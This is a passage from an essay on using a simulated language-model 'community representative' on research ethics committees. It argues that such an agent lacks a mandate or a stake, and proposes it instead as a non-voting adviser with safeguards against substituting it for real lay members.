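Nobody has chosen the agent to speak for them, either. Under Brazilian rules in force until 2020, by contrast, organisations representing users of the public health service were supposed to nominate each committee's community representative, according to Santos and Guerriero (2022), in *Professional and academic profile of the Brazilian research ethics committees*. Such an organisation could brief its nominee before a vote and complain afterwards. It could try to do the same with a language model, but the hospital or the developer would still control the prompt.

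A hospital that writes the persona of its community's representative controls its own critic's instructions, which is a serious problem. It can revise them if the objections become inconvenient, perhaps in good faith because it considers the objections unrealistic. A human member pressed to change their objections can complain publicly or resign.

Many real lay members also lack a stake or a mandate. Nobody in the community elected Butcher, and Tumilty and colleagues found evidence that boards recruit lay members unsystematically. Accountability is limited too, because institutions collect very little evidence on whether their boards' decisions protect participants, as Eder notes in *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research in the United States* (2023). It can therefore seem unfair to demand a stake, a mandate or accountability from a simulation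 when committees often don't get them from human members.

A human committee member can become a group's representative. For example, a hospital could ask a parents' group to nominate someone, who could hold a meeting before the vote and report back afterwards. Better prompts would give a language-model agent better information, but they wouldn't give anyone a say in the decision.

Real communities also make demands that a designer might not think to include in a persona. Eder describes a community board at the Morehouse School of Medicine that required research projects to benefit the community. Under US guidance, IRBs should not count new jobs or clinics as benefits of research, so a persona built around the official criteria would be unlikely to ask for them. A model prompted to go beyond those criteria might suggest them, but it could not negotiate with the researchers on the community's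 behalf or withdraw the community's cooperation if they refused.

### An adviser beside the human members

There is still a good case for using a simulated representative as a non-voting adviser, since committees already take advice from people who don't make the decisions. In *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*, a US survey, 55.4% of respondents said their institution's board used outside experts, most often for scientific knowledge its members lacked. Only 18.4% of those invited responded, so the true share could be quite different. The Bronx Community Research Review Board, another of Eder's examples, advised researchers on local concerns and made clear that it was not an IRB.

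A model could be most useful to the lay members themselves. If they concentrate on the consent form partly because the rest of the protocol is too technical, a private explanation before the meeting might help them question more of it. Lay members who would hesitate to ask a room of doctors for an explanation might be willing to ask a model. For the sleep-app study, it could explain in plain language what the location records contain and suggest questions for the investigator.

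A model could also help when a study involves a group that nobody on the committee knows well. No committee can have a member from every community, and even lay members can be hard to find. Almost half of the 84 Brazilian chairs who answered Santos and Guerriero's survey said that community representatives were hard to get. A model could list possible concerns for the committee to discuss with an outside group, such as a patients' charity.

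The same shortage makes misuse tempting, because a committee that has spent a year looking for a lay member may settle for the simulated one. Rules could prevent this by not counting the agent towards the required membership. The heading "Possible concerns to check with parents" would also describe the agent's report more accurately than "The parents' view", which implies that parents were consulted.

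Lay members might also defer to the model as they now defer to scientists. A hospital could test whether they do by giving them the model's explanation for a random half of new applications. If the explanation helps, lay members should ask more questions about parts of the protocol beyond the consent form, including questions the model did not suggest. If they only read out the model's questions, the hospital will not be hearing any more from the community.
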